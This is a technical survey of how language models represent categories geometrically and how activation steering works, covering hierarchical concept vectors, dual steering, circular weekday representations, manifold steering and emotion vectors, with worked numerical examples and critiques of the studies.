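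The mammal and bird vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be a problem for sparse autoencoders, which look for separate features for animal, mammal and bird. It may be easier to separate the animal vector from the vectors that are added to it to get mammal or bird.

### The causal inner product

Whether two token vectors are at a right angle depends on the choice of coordinates, which the model's behaviour doesn't determine. For example, the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle. If we halve the second coordinate of every token vector and double the second coordinate of every activation, every score g(y)·x stays the same, so the model writes the same text. But the two token vectors are now (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.6.

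So the theory needs a rule for choosing coordinates. Its rule is that two concepts should be at a right angle if one can change either without the other, as with the language of a word and the gender of the person it describes. An inner product (a way of computing lengths and angles) with this property is called causal. In practice, Park and colleagues estimate the coordinates by whitening the output matrix:

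g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the token's original vector, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the average, the predicted right angles disappeared.

### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of synsets, or sets of synonyms. Park and colleagues treated each synset as a category containing all the words below it, with their plurals, tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. The noun results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

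To estimate a category's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words have nearly the same projection and stand well apart from the rest of the vocabulary. Then they ran three checks:

- They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words fell to about 0.
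- They compared the vectors of different categories. Categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors. With shuffled token vectors, siblings such as mammal and bird were nearly at right angles.
- They measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0, as predicted.

The first check is the most convincing because it tests predictions on words that were not used in the estimate. But it may be somewhat easier to pass than it looks. If the split was made over individual word forms, "dog" could be in one part and "Dogs" in the other.

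### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and simplices would appear whatever the categories were. They ran the original code in three settings where, in their view, the geometry should have been absent:

- The first had emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. They expected these two vectors to point in opposite directions, but they looked orthogonal.
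- The second had five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects. These also showed right angles and formed a simplex.
- In the third, they replaced the trained output matrix with a random one, and the animal categories still produced both patterns.

Part of the explanation is that two random vectors of 2,048 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular. Whitening pushes token vectors further apart. A few random points in a space this large almost never lie on a common line or plane, so four categories form a simplex (a tetrahedron) whether or not the categories are meaningful.

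The simplex objection seems right to me about the shape. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park says the contribution is giving the vectors lengths, from which polytopes follow, and that the theory also predicts that each category's words will gather at its corner. But the published pictures of this show the same words that were used to estimate the corners. With about a hundred words and 2,048 dimensions, some vector will nearly always give those words equal projections, so only held-out words can test the prediction.

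High dimension alone doesn't, however, produce the right angles between parent and step. If the parent p and the child c were unrelated, with equal length and a right angle between them, the step c − p would have a cosine of −0.71 with p, because the step contains −p. When Park and colleagues assigned each child a random category as its parent, the cosines were also far from zero.

A nonsense hierarchy passes the test because the child's words are also among the parent's words. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six letters as the whole vocabulary, each with its own coordinate. A made-up category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

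blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)  and  lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of blegg with lant is ⅓, and so is the dot product of blegg with itself. The dot product of blegg with the step lant − blegg is therefore zero. (Golechha and colleagues write blegg as the sum of its members, in which case the result is −2 and this particular relation fails. Averages repair the argument, and they are also closer to the estimates that Park and colleagues used.)

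Park and colleagues found the same effect in their shuffled control. With all the words included, the shuffled vectors were as orthogonal as the real ones. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so a child category's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2.

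That number is roughly what one should expect from categories whose words have nothing in common, because the average of unrelated word vectors depends entirely on which words are sampled. If all word vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a 70% sample gives a cosine of about −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.14 when it has a fifth. For real categories, both samples estimate the same underlying vector, so resampling has little effect. The resampled test is therefore good evidence that the right angles reflect meaning, at least in the output matrix.

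Park also disputes the emotion result. He says the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy, and that when he estimated one from the same word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference between the two was 0.68, far from a right angle. These figures correct the plot, but they also confirm that joy and sadness don't point in opposite directions. The theory doesn't require them to, because both are emotions and their vectors should share an "emotion" component, just as the mammal and bird vectors share "animal".

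Golechha and colleagues object that such a geometry makes it impossible to steer both ways along one vector, and their objection applies to these vectors. In the three-dimensional example, subtracting the mammal vector lowers the scores of mammal words by 8 but doesn't change bird words relative to other non-mammal words, so it doesn't make the model favor birds over chairs. To steer toward birds, one has to add the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

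### A hierarchy from word co-occurrence

The geometry could reflect meaning without the model having any mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the geometry to how often words appear near each other in text. They start by observing that words close together in the WordNet tree co-occur more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and that this excess falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree.

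Word2vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word a single fixed vector, learns from just these statistics. Its vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix, which are the main patterns of variation in it. To see what the patterns look like, take four words: bird, fish, flower and tree. Score each word's association with itself as 1, with its sibling as 0.4, and with the two words on the other branch as 0.1. The matrix is

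| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fish | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flower | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

and its eigenvectors, from strongest to weakest, are

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.6, which treats all four alike
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.2, which separates animals from plants
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.6, which separate bird from fish and flower from tree

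The broad division comes before the fine ones whenever siblings co-occur more than words on different branches. The division between animals and plants is also at a right angle to the division between birds and fish. Park and colleagues derived this relation, among others, from their definition, but here it follows from the symmetry of the table, without reference to what adding a vector to an activation should do.

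Nava and Wyart prove the same coarse-to-fine order for larger regular trees, including the general words at the branching points. They tested this order on many small trees sampled from WordNet and report that it holds in word2vec and extends well to Gemma 2B's output vectors. Real co-occurrence data is noisier than the table, so they expect the right angles to be approximate.

Nava and Wyart's account differs from the high-dimensionality objection of Golechha and colleagues, though both make the geometry less remarkable. If high dimensionality explained the whole pattern, shuffling the words would make no difference. On Nava and Wyart's account, shuffling should destroy it, because the pattern depends on which words occur together. Their theory concerns word2vec, and the agreement with Gemma doesn't prove that Gemma acquired its geometry in the same way. But since a far simpler model has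 the same geometry, finding it in a language model is weak evidence of how that model uses it.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and covers only the output matrix. The paper therefore studies hierarchies in the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. Whitening the output matrix gives suitable coordinates only for the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the earlier layers as an open problem.

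### What the geometry predicts about steering

Park and colleagues tested an intervention that added the contrast between two categories to the final activation. They computed the change in the log of the probability ratio between pairs of words, first for the categories they steered between and then for a pair of subcategories of one of them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs.

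| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Steering from plants to animals did not change the balance of mammals and reptiles on average, but it often changed the odds between individual words. The shift in log-odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds typically changed by a factor of about 3.4 in one direction or the other. This shift grows in proportion to the steering strength, so at five times the strength the factor would be over 400. Strong steering would therefore favour a few animals, even though the categories stay balanced on average.

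The experiment is also closer to measuring the output matrix than to steering as other studies practise it. Adding a vector changes the log ratio by the dot product of that vector with the difference between two token vectors, whatever the prompt, so the experiment didn't require generating any text. The vectors came from the full word lists, including the test words.

A more basic problem is that log ratios between pairs of words don't determine their probabilities, which also depend on every other word in the vocabulary. Return to the three-dimensional example and steer from mammals to birds by adding multiples of (0, −2, 2). This multiplies the probability of birds and divides that of mammals by the same factor, and then the softmax rescales everything to add up to 100%. Start from a prompt after which the next word is a mammal 90% of the time:

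| Multiple added | Mammal | Bird | Not an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.425 | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% |

At the middle strength, the factor is about 30. Mammals have already lost most of their probability and birds have gained little in absolute terms, so words that steering doesn't target now get most of the probability. The steered model therefore mostly stops writing about animals at this strength, even though the vectors satisfy every condition of the theory. The theory says that steering towards a category preserves the balance within it, but doesn't ensure that steering within a category preserves the category's total probability.

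*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in real models. Three of the four researchers also worked on the polytope paper, and they now use the point about log ratios to criticise their own earlier tests. They took one prompt that leads to "Paris" and another that leads to "Berlin" and followed the straight line between the two activations. Near the middle, both cities became unlikely, and words that could follow either prompt, such as "the" and "called", became more likely. Moving along a straight line between activations in effect multiplies the two sets of probabilities together, so it favours outputs that both allow. With an image model, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog.

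### Dual steering

The alternative is to average the probabilities themselves. Halfway between the two ends of the table, this would give 45% mammals, 45% birds and 10% other words. Park, Nief and colleagues get there through a second set of coordinates for the activation, the average of the token vectors weighted by their probabilities:

φ(x) = Σ P(y | x) g(y)

For the last layer, φ(x) describes the same state as x, but a straight line in φ is usually a curve in x. Dual steering adds the concept's direction β in these coordinates:

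φ(x′) = φ(x) + tβ

In the example, β = (0, −4, 4), the vector of a bird word minus that of a mammal word. Adding tβ to the average moves exactly a share t of the probability from mammals to birds, and the other words stay at 9.9%.

Real vocabularies are less neat, but Park, Nief and colleagues prove a general result. Let β be a linear probe, a set of weights used to estimate from an activation how likely one side of a binary concept is compared with the other. Of the many activations that give a chosen probe reading, the one whose output probabilities differ least from the original lies on the dual path, if such a minimum exists. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. Ordinary steering instead finds the activation closest to the original in straight-line distance, but a small change in the activation can change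 the output substantially.

The theorem also covers off-target change. In a continuation of "He is my", steering from male to female should turn "father" into "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. If the concept affects only how probability is split within each pair of words, dual steering also minimises the change in each pair's combined probability and in the probabilities of neutral words. This result requires the probe's output to determine the balance between the two sides, which no probe trained on finite data can guarantee.

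In practice, the method takes many small steps. At each one it solves

(Cov[g | x] + αI) v = β

and moves the activation a little way along v. The covariance describes which token vectors currently vary among the likely outputs. When only "father" and "uncle" are likely, it contains no variation between male and female words, and without the term αI the equation may have no solution. The extra term lets the step spread probability to more words until female ones come into play. If α is very large, v points along β and the method reduces to ordinary steering.

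Park, Nief and colleagues compared dual steering with ordinary steering on the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, using text from the web. The concepts included turning a base verb into its third-person, past or "-ing" form and turning English words into French ones. On a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs gave much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". They compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target, so any advantage of dual steering couldn't come just from steering less. For English to French, dual steering kept the total probability of the word pairs steadier and changed the rest of the distribution less, as measured by KL divergence and the ranking of the most likely words.

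Dual steering's advantage over ordinary steering depends on the vector. With the usual vector, the difference in mean activations, ordinary steering kept the probability of the word pairs fairly constant for several concepts, and off-target divergence stayed low. The rankings could still shift considerably, so dual steering remained safer. Dual steering helped more when the vector was a difference between φ coordinates, which few people use for steering.

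All of these concepts are binary, and the experiments measure next-token probabilities, not effects on longer passages. Extending the method to animals would require a new definition of off-target change as well as more probes, because the current definition depends on pairs such as "father" and "mother", and "dog" has no such counterpart among the birds. One could instead require the total probability of animal words to stay constant, as it does in the example. That would keep the model on the subject of animals, but it wouldn't determine how to divide the probability among the birds.

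## Days of the week as points on a circle

The days of the week are a categorical concept with seven values. Unlike animals, they have a repeating order. A circle suits this order because it places each day between the day before and the day after. Language models represent the days in roughly this shape, and researchers have tried to steer along the curve instead of in a straight line. They disagree about whether the points between the days represent anything.

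### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is more likely to represent a circle with many dictionary vectors, each pointing to a different part of it, than with the two that would suffice, because both of those would have to be active most of the time, which training penalises. Neighbouring vectors on the circle then have a high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues linked all dictionary vectors whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the main directions of variation. In GPT-2 small, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found the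 days of the week and the months.

A plot with two axes doesn't prove that a feature is two-dimensional, since it may show two unrelated features at once. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The parts are never active together. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own coordinate.

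A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle are irreducible. If their coordinates were independent, the points would form a rectangular grid, which seven points can do only if they all lie on one line. For the second condition, Engels and colleagues measure how many points fit into a thin, straight band where one coordinate is close to zero. A line can pass through at most two of the seven days. By contrast, if every dog breed has its own coordinate, each coordinate is zero for all breeds but one.

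By this definition, the weekdays are a single two-dimensional feature, while animals that each had their own coordinate would be many one-dimensional features. The circle still lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace of rank 2. Engels and colleagues accept that the weekday representation is linear in this sense and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. If day k sits at an angle of 360k/7 degrees, moving forward two days means rotating by about 103 degrees. The researchers removed the model's original representation and wrote a point on the circle in its place. If the model relies on this point, replacing Monday's point with Friday's while keeping the question the same should change its answer from Wednesday to Sunday. From such interventions,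 they concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation for these questions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also found that mentioning an early time of day moved the activation slightly towards the previous day, and a late time towards the next, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

### Fitting a curve through the days

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steer along such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, they build the curve as follows:

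1. They ask the model 49 questions, combining seven starting days with steps of one to seven days. They record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32.
2. They keep the 64 main directions of variation and average the activations for each correct answer, which gives seven centroids.
3. They give each centroid an angle, calculated from its position along the first two of these directions.
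4. They fit a periodic cubic spline through the centroids. In each of the 64 coordinates, a cubic curve joins each day to the next, and the slopes and curvatures match where the pieces meet, including where Sunday meets Monday.

The angles come from the activations, so the researcher doesn't have to supply the calendar order, but does have to know the correct answer to each question and decide that the curve should close.

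Wurgaft and colleagues fit a second curve to the model's output. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. They replace each probability p with its square root. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 1, so every output lies on a sphere of radius 1. Distances between these points give the Hellinger distance between two outputs:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

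This distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. It is about 0.54 between an output that puts all its probability on Monday and one split evenly between Monday and Tuesday. In these coordinates, the researchers can fit the same kind of spline to the average output for each day. They fit it on a flat surface that touches the sphere and then project it back onto the sphere, so every point on the curve is a valid set of probabilities.

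The two curves match closely. For weekdays, distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations correlate at 0.89. For months, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.53.

To steer between two days, one can move at a steady pace along the activation curve or along the straight line between the centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues call the first manifold steering and the second linear steering.

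### From Monday to Thursday by hand

Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line, or chord, from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint of the curved path is in the same direction from the centre, but at distance 1.

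To turn positions into probabilities, let each day's score be ten times the dot product of its point with the current position, and apply the softmax function:

| Share of the path covered | Along the circle | Along the chord |
|---|---|---|
| None | Monday 96% | Monday 96% |
| One third | Tuesday 96% | Monday 52%, Tuesday 41% |
| Half | Tuesday 50%, Wednesday 50% | Tuesday 40%, Wednesday 40%, Monday 9%, Thursday 9% |
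| Two thirds | Wednesday 96% | Thursday 52%, Wednesday 41% |
| All | Thursday 96% | Thursday 96% |

The chord passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, but each peaks at only about 54%, Tuesday just before the midpoint and Wednesday just after it. Near the centre of the circle, all the scores shrink towards zero, so no day scores much higher than the others.

In the real model, linear steering often skipped the days in between. A flat circle doesn't explain this, but seven centroids can span up to six dimensions. Suppose that each day also has its own component, at right angles to the circle and to the other days' components, that adds d to its score before the multiplication by ten. At the midpoint of the chord, half of Monday's component and half of Thursday's remain, so both days score 0.05 + d/2, while Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20. If d is above about 0.3, the most likely day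 jumps straight from Monday to Thursday. The spline avoids this because it passes through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids, which include those days' own components.

### How much the curve helped

Wurgaft and colleagues steered between pairs of values in 50 steps, on 16 prompts each, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. At each step, they compared the output p with the nearest point q on the curve by computing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when p lies on the curve. The table gives the sum over all the steps, so lower figures mean more natural outputs.

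| Task | Questions used to fit the curve | Manifold steering | Linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Linear steering strayed about 2.8 times as far on average. Both figures are small for weekdays. Spread over 50 steps, they correspond to typical overlaps with a natural output of 98.2% for linear steering and 99.3% for the other method. For ages, the overlaps are about 76% and 90%. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single value, much as it did halfway between "Paris" and "Berlin" in the study by Park, Nief and colleagues.

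The comparison is imperfect because the two methods replace different amounts of the activation. Manifold steering changes only the 64 main directions and keeps the rest of what the prompt produced, while linear steering overwrites all 4,096 numbers. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from linear steering discarding information about the prompt, rather than from the shape of the path.

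A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and could change only the first 32 of the 64 directions. It produced bent paths that resembled the activation curve. On a measure of this resemblance, where 1 is a perfect match, the bent paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and the straight line scored 0.42. The fit was worst for ages, where the bent paths scored 0.47 and the straight line 0.24. Natural intermediate outputs thus seem to require a bent path, although it need not follow the spline exactly.

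The method also extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model long random walks across it. They then fitted a surface to the activations, and moving along one axis of the surface changed the predicted column but not the row. All of these tasks have a known layout and single-token answers. The experiments don't test whether a curve helps steer longer text about a weekday.

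### Seven spokes instead of a ring

A smooth curve through seven points doesn't imply that the model uses the points in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, test this with the same type of spline, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. For a prompt about a day with centroid c, they change the activation a to

x = a + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is the point on the spline at position u. This keeps whatever sets the prompt apart from the average prompt for that day. When u is exactly at Thursday, the formula for a Monday prompt adds the Thursday centroid minus the Monday centroid, which is an ordinary difference in means. So the curve makes no difference to someone who only wants to change one day to another.

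They also vary the distance from the centre by replacing σ(u) with μ + r(σ(u) − μ), where μ is the mean of the seven centroids. The target is at the centre when r = 0, on the ring when r = 1, and outside the ring when r > 1. At each point on this grid, they measure how strongly small changes to the activation at layer 2 affect layer 28. Other work suggests that the activations a model normally produces lie in regions where small changes have little effect.

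Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, so the ring's radius was not special. When Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring at a constant speed at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, changed the output more smoothly. This is probably because the few layers after layer 28 turn positions fairly directly into probabilities, while the many layers after layer 2 can pull an in-between point towards one day or the other.

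The size of the contrast depends on the direction of the small change. Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive to changes along the ring between days as at the days themselves, and the ratio was 6.68 for Mistral 7B and 1.34 for GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Low sensitivity is also only indirect evidence that an activation is normal, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. In their other tests, they looked for something that the gaps between days might represent.

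In prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}," early and late hours moved the activation towards the neighbouring day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early prompts, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

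Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre along the line from one day's point. For neighbouring days, these lines are too close together to tell clearly whether the activation follows one of them. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Questions with larger steps left the model less certain, and their activations formed separate rings.

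**Ordinary text.** Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The points for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, and found that all seven points had mostly shifted together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and the points formed seven separate clusters.

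Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday ring is better understood as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The centroids clearly affect the output, but the curve between them does not appear to represent a continuous quantity. This doesn't contradict the finding that a curved path gives more orderly outputs late in the model, since Gupta and colleagues never compared the curve with a chord. Their conclusion also may not extend to ages or colours, which vary more continuously than weekdays.

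### Addition instead of rotation

The model may not use the circle to calculate the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

They first located small subspaces that hold the starting month, the step and the answer. At the last token, the starting month and the step come together in layer 18, but the circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. They then copied the answer subspace from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model wrote 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Copying gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers with an extra hundred. The copied information also distinguished 3 from 15, even though both correspond to March. In the other direction, copying from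 "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February.

The model does use circles to add, but their periods are those of decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10. A sum n is at an angle of 360n/T degrees on a circle with period T. For n = 14, the angle is 144 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 288 degrees on the circle of period 5. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using ordinary sums, then steered questions about months, weekdays and hours by changing the angles. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, and steering it to 6 should change July to June. The steering worked only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum too.

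These results weaken the idea that the model finds the answer by rotating around the weekday circle. They are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving the starting day to a new point on its circle would change one of the numbers that the model adds. Engels and colleagues also studied different models, which may calculate differently. Steering at layer 28 comes after the addition and changes the finished answer, whereas steering the decimal circles at layer 18 can change the sum itself.

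### A path without labelled days

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, object that the spline requires a labelled centroid for every value and a decision about whether the curve closes. It also offers no path between points that aren't on it. (They add that the researcher must supply the order, which holds for letters and ages but not for weekdays, whose angles come from the activations.)

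Their alternative learns a measure of distance. They train a small network to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The training needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven weekday names, but no label for each prompt. The length of a small step Δ from an activation h is then

√(‖J(h)Δ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²)

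where J(h) describes how quickly the code changes and ε is a small number. Steps that hardly affect the output cost almost nothing. A search starts with the straight line between two centroids and adjusts it to make the total length as small as possible. In mathematics, a rule that assigns lengths to small steps in this way is a Riemannian metric, and a shortest path under it is a geodesic.

The table compares the three methods on the same four tasks. Departure is again the distance from natural outputs, though its scale may differ from the earlier table's. The straight line and the spline start and end at the same points, so their final probabilities are the same.

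| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Departure, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Departure, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Length of the output path, spline | 0.238 | 0.926 | 0.633 | 8.135 |
| Length of the output path, learned path | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.252 | 1.095 |
| Final probability of the target, straight line or spline | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
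| Final probability of the target, learned path | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

The learned path moves the output along a shorter route than the spline on three tasks, but a longer one on weekdays. It is more natural than the spline for weekdays and months, and less natural for letters and ages. It also skips more of the intermediate values when there are more of them. For ages, it passed through 14% of these values, while the spline passed through 95%.

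Much of the learned method's advantage probably comes from how much of the activation it replaces, rather than from its path. It replaces the whole activation, while the straight line and the spline here replace only 64 directions. The final probability depends only on the endpoint, so the learned method's higher figures must come from replacing more of the activation. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their networks to the same 64 directions, none steered better than the straight line. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and list a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions as a control still to run.

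For the days of the week, they also repeated the search with an exact calculation of how each step changes the model's output, instead of the learned code. The two paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This supports using the learned code in place of the exact calculation, but the paths would also agree this closely if both searches had barely moved from the same straight line.

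In the later study, which used equal replacement, the spline was no more natural than the straight line on weekdays, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had found a nearly threefold difference with unequal replacement. This makes the unequal replacement a more serious concern, but it doesn't cleanly refute the original claim for the spline, because neither baseline moved the model far towards its target in the later study.

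Other methods bend the path by changing coordinates. Oozeer and colleagues mention one by Vu and Nguyen (2025) that steers by angles, and one by Raval and colleagues (2026), *Curveball Steering*, that uses kernel principal component analysis. The kernel method describes activations with polynomials of their coordinates and moves in a straight line in that description. This can help keep the path on a circle. For example, the ordinary midpoint of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle through them centred at the origin. Averaging the squares of the coordinates and then taking square roots gives (0.71, 0.71), which is on the circle. Neither method needs a curve through labelled centroids, but the chosen coordinates may not suit the concept.

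### Why weekdays form a circle and animals do not

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* that word statistics alone can produce a circle. They start by assuming that the association between two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are in the week.

As an invented example, give each day an association of 1 with itself, 0.6 with its neighbours, 0.3 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. Each row of the resulting 7 × 7 table is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in any such table are waves around the week:

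- a constant, with eigenvalue 3.0, which treats all days alike
- two waves with one cycle per week, both with eigenvalue 1.43
- two waves with two cycles per week, both with eigenvalue 0.32
- two waves with three cycles per week, both with eigenvalue 0.25

The two strongest waves after the constant are cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day k. Using them as coordinates puts the days on a circle in calendar order. This requires no weekday arithmetic, which fits the finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can contain the circle without using it for that arithmetic. Real statistics are less regular, and the days in Llama are less evenly spaced.

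The weaker waves move the days out of the plane enough to make linear steering skip days. If a model used the numbers in the table as its scores, Monday and Thursday would each score (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 halfway from Monday to Thursday, while Tuesday and Wednesday would each score (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday would ever be the most likely day.

Animals have no such symmetry. Penguins are closer to ostriches than to salmon, but no single step takes each animal to the next, as adding a day takes Monday to Tuesday. One could still choose an order and fit a spline through the animals' centroids, but seven items can form 360 closed loops, and fifty animals can form about 3 × 10⁶². A computer could look for the shortest loop. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop through the weekday centroids follows the calendar. The shortest loop through the animal centroids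 would give each animal only two neighbours. A penguin might come between an ostrich and a seal, with the other birds further along. Two similar animals could then be far apart on the curve, and a path between them would run through all the animals in between.

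## Choosing among emotions, tones and roles

A question about weekdays has one answer, so Monday and Thursday exclude each other. Tones can combine, because a reply can be both concise and empathetic. Only some emotions can combine, since a character can be sad and calm at once, but hardly calm and panicked. When values exclude each other, a steering method has to pick one and suppress the rest, and a point halfway between two of them may be meaningless. To steer towards several compatible values, the method has to raise all of them without letting one weaken another.

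### A vector for each of 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the mean over its stories minus the mean over all the emotions. The stories for every emotion cover the same topics, so the subtraction largely cancels the effect of topic. They also removed from the vectors the directions that explain half of the variance in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

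Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, have similar vectors, and opposites such as joy and sadness have negative cosine similarities. Park reported a positive cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness for Gemma's output matrix, probably because those two vectors share an "emotion" component. Subtracting the mean over all the emotions removes that component.

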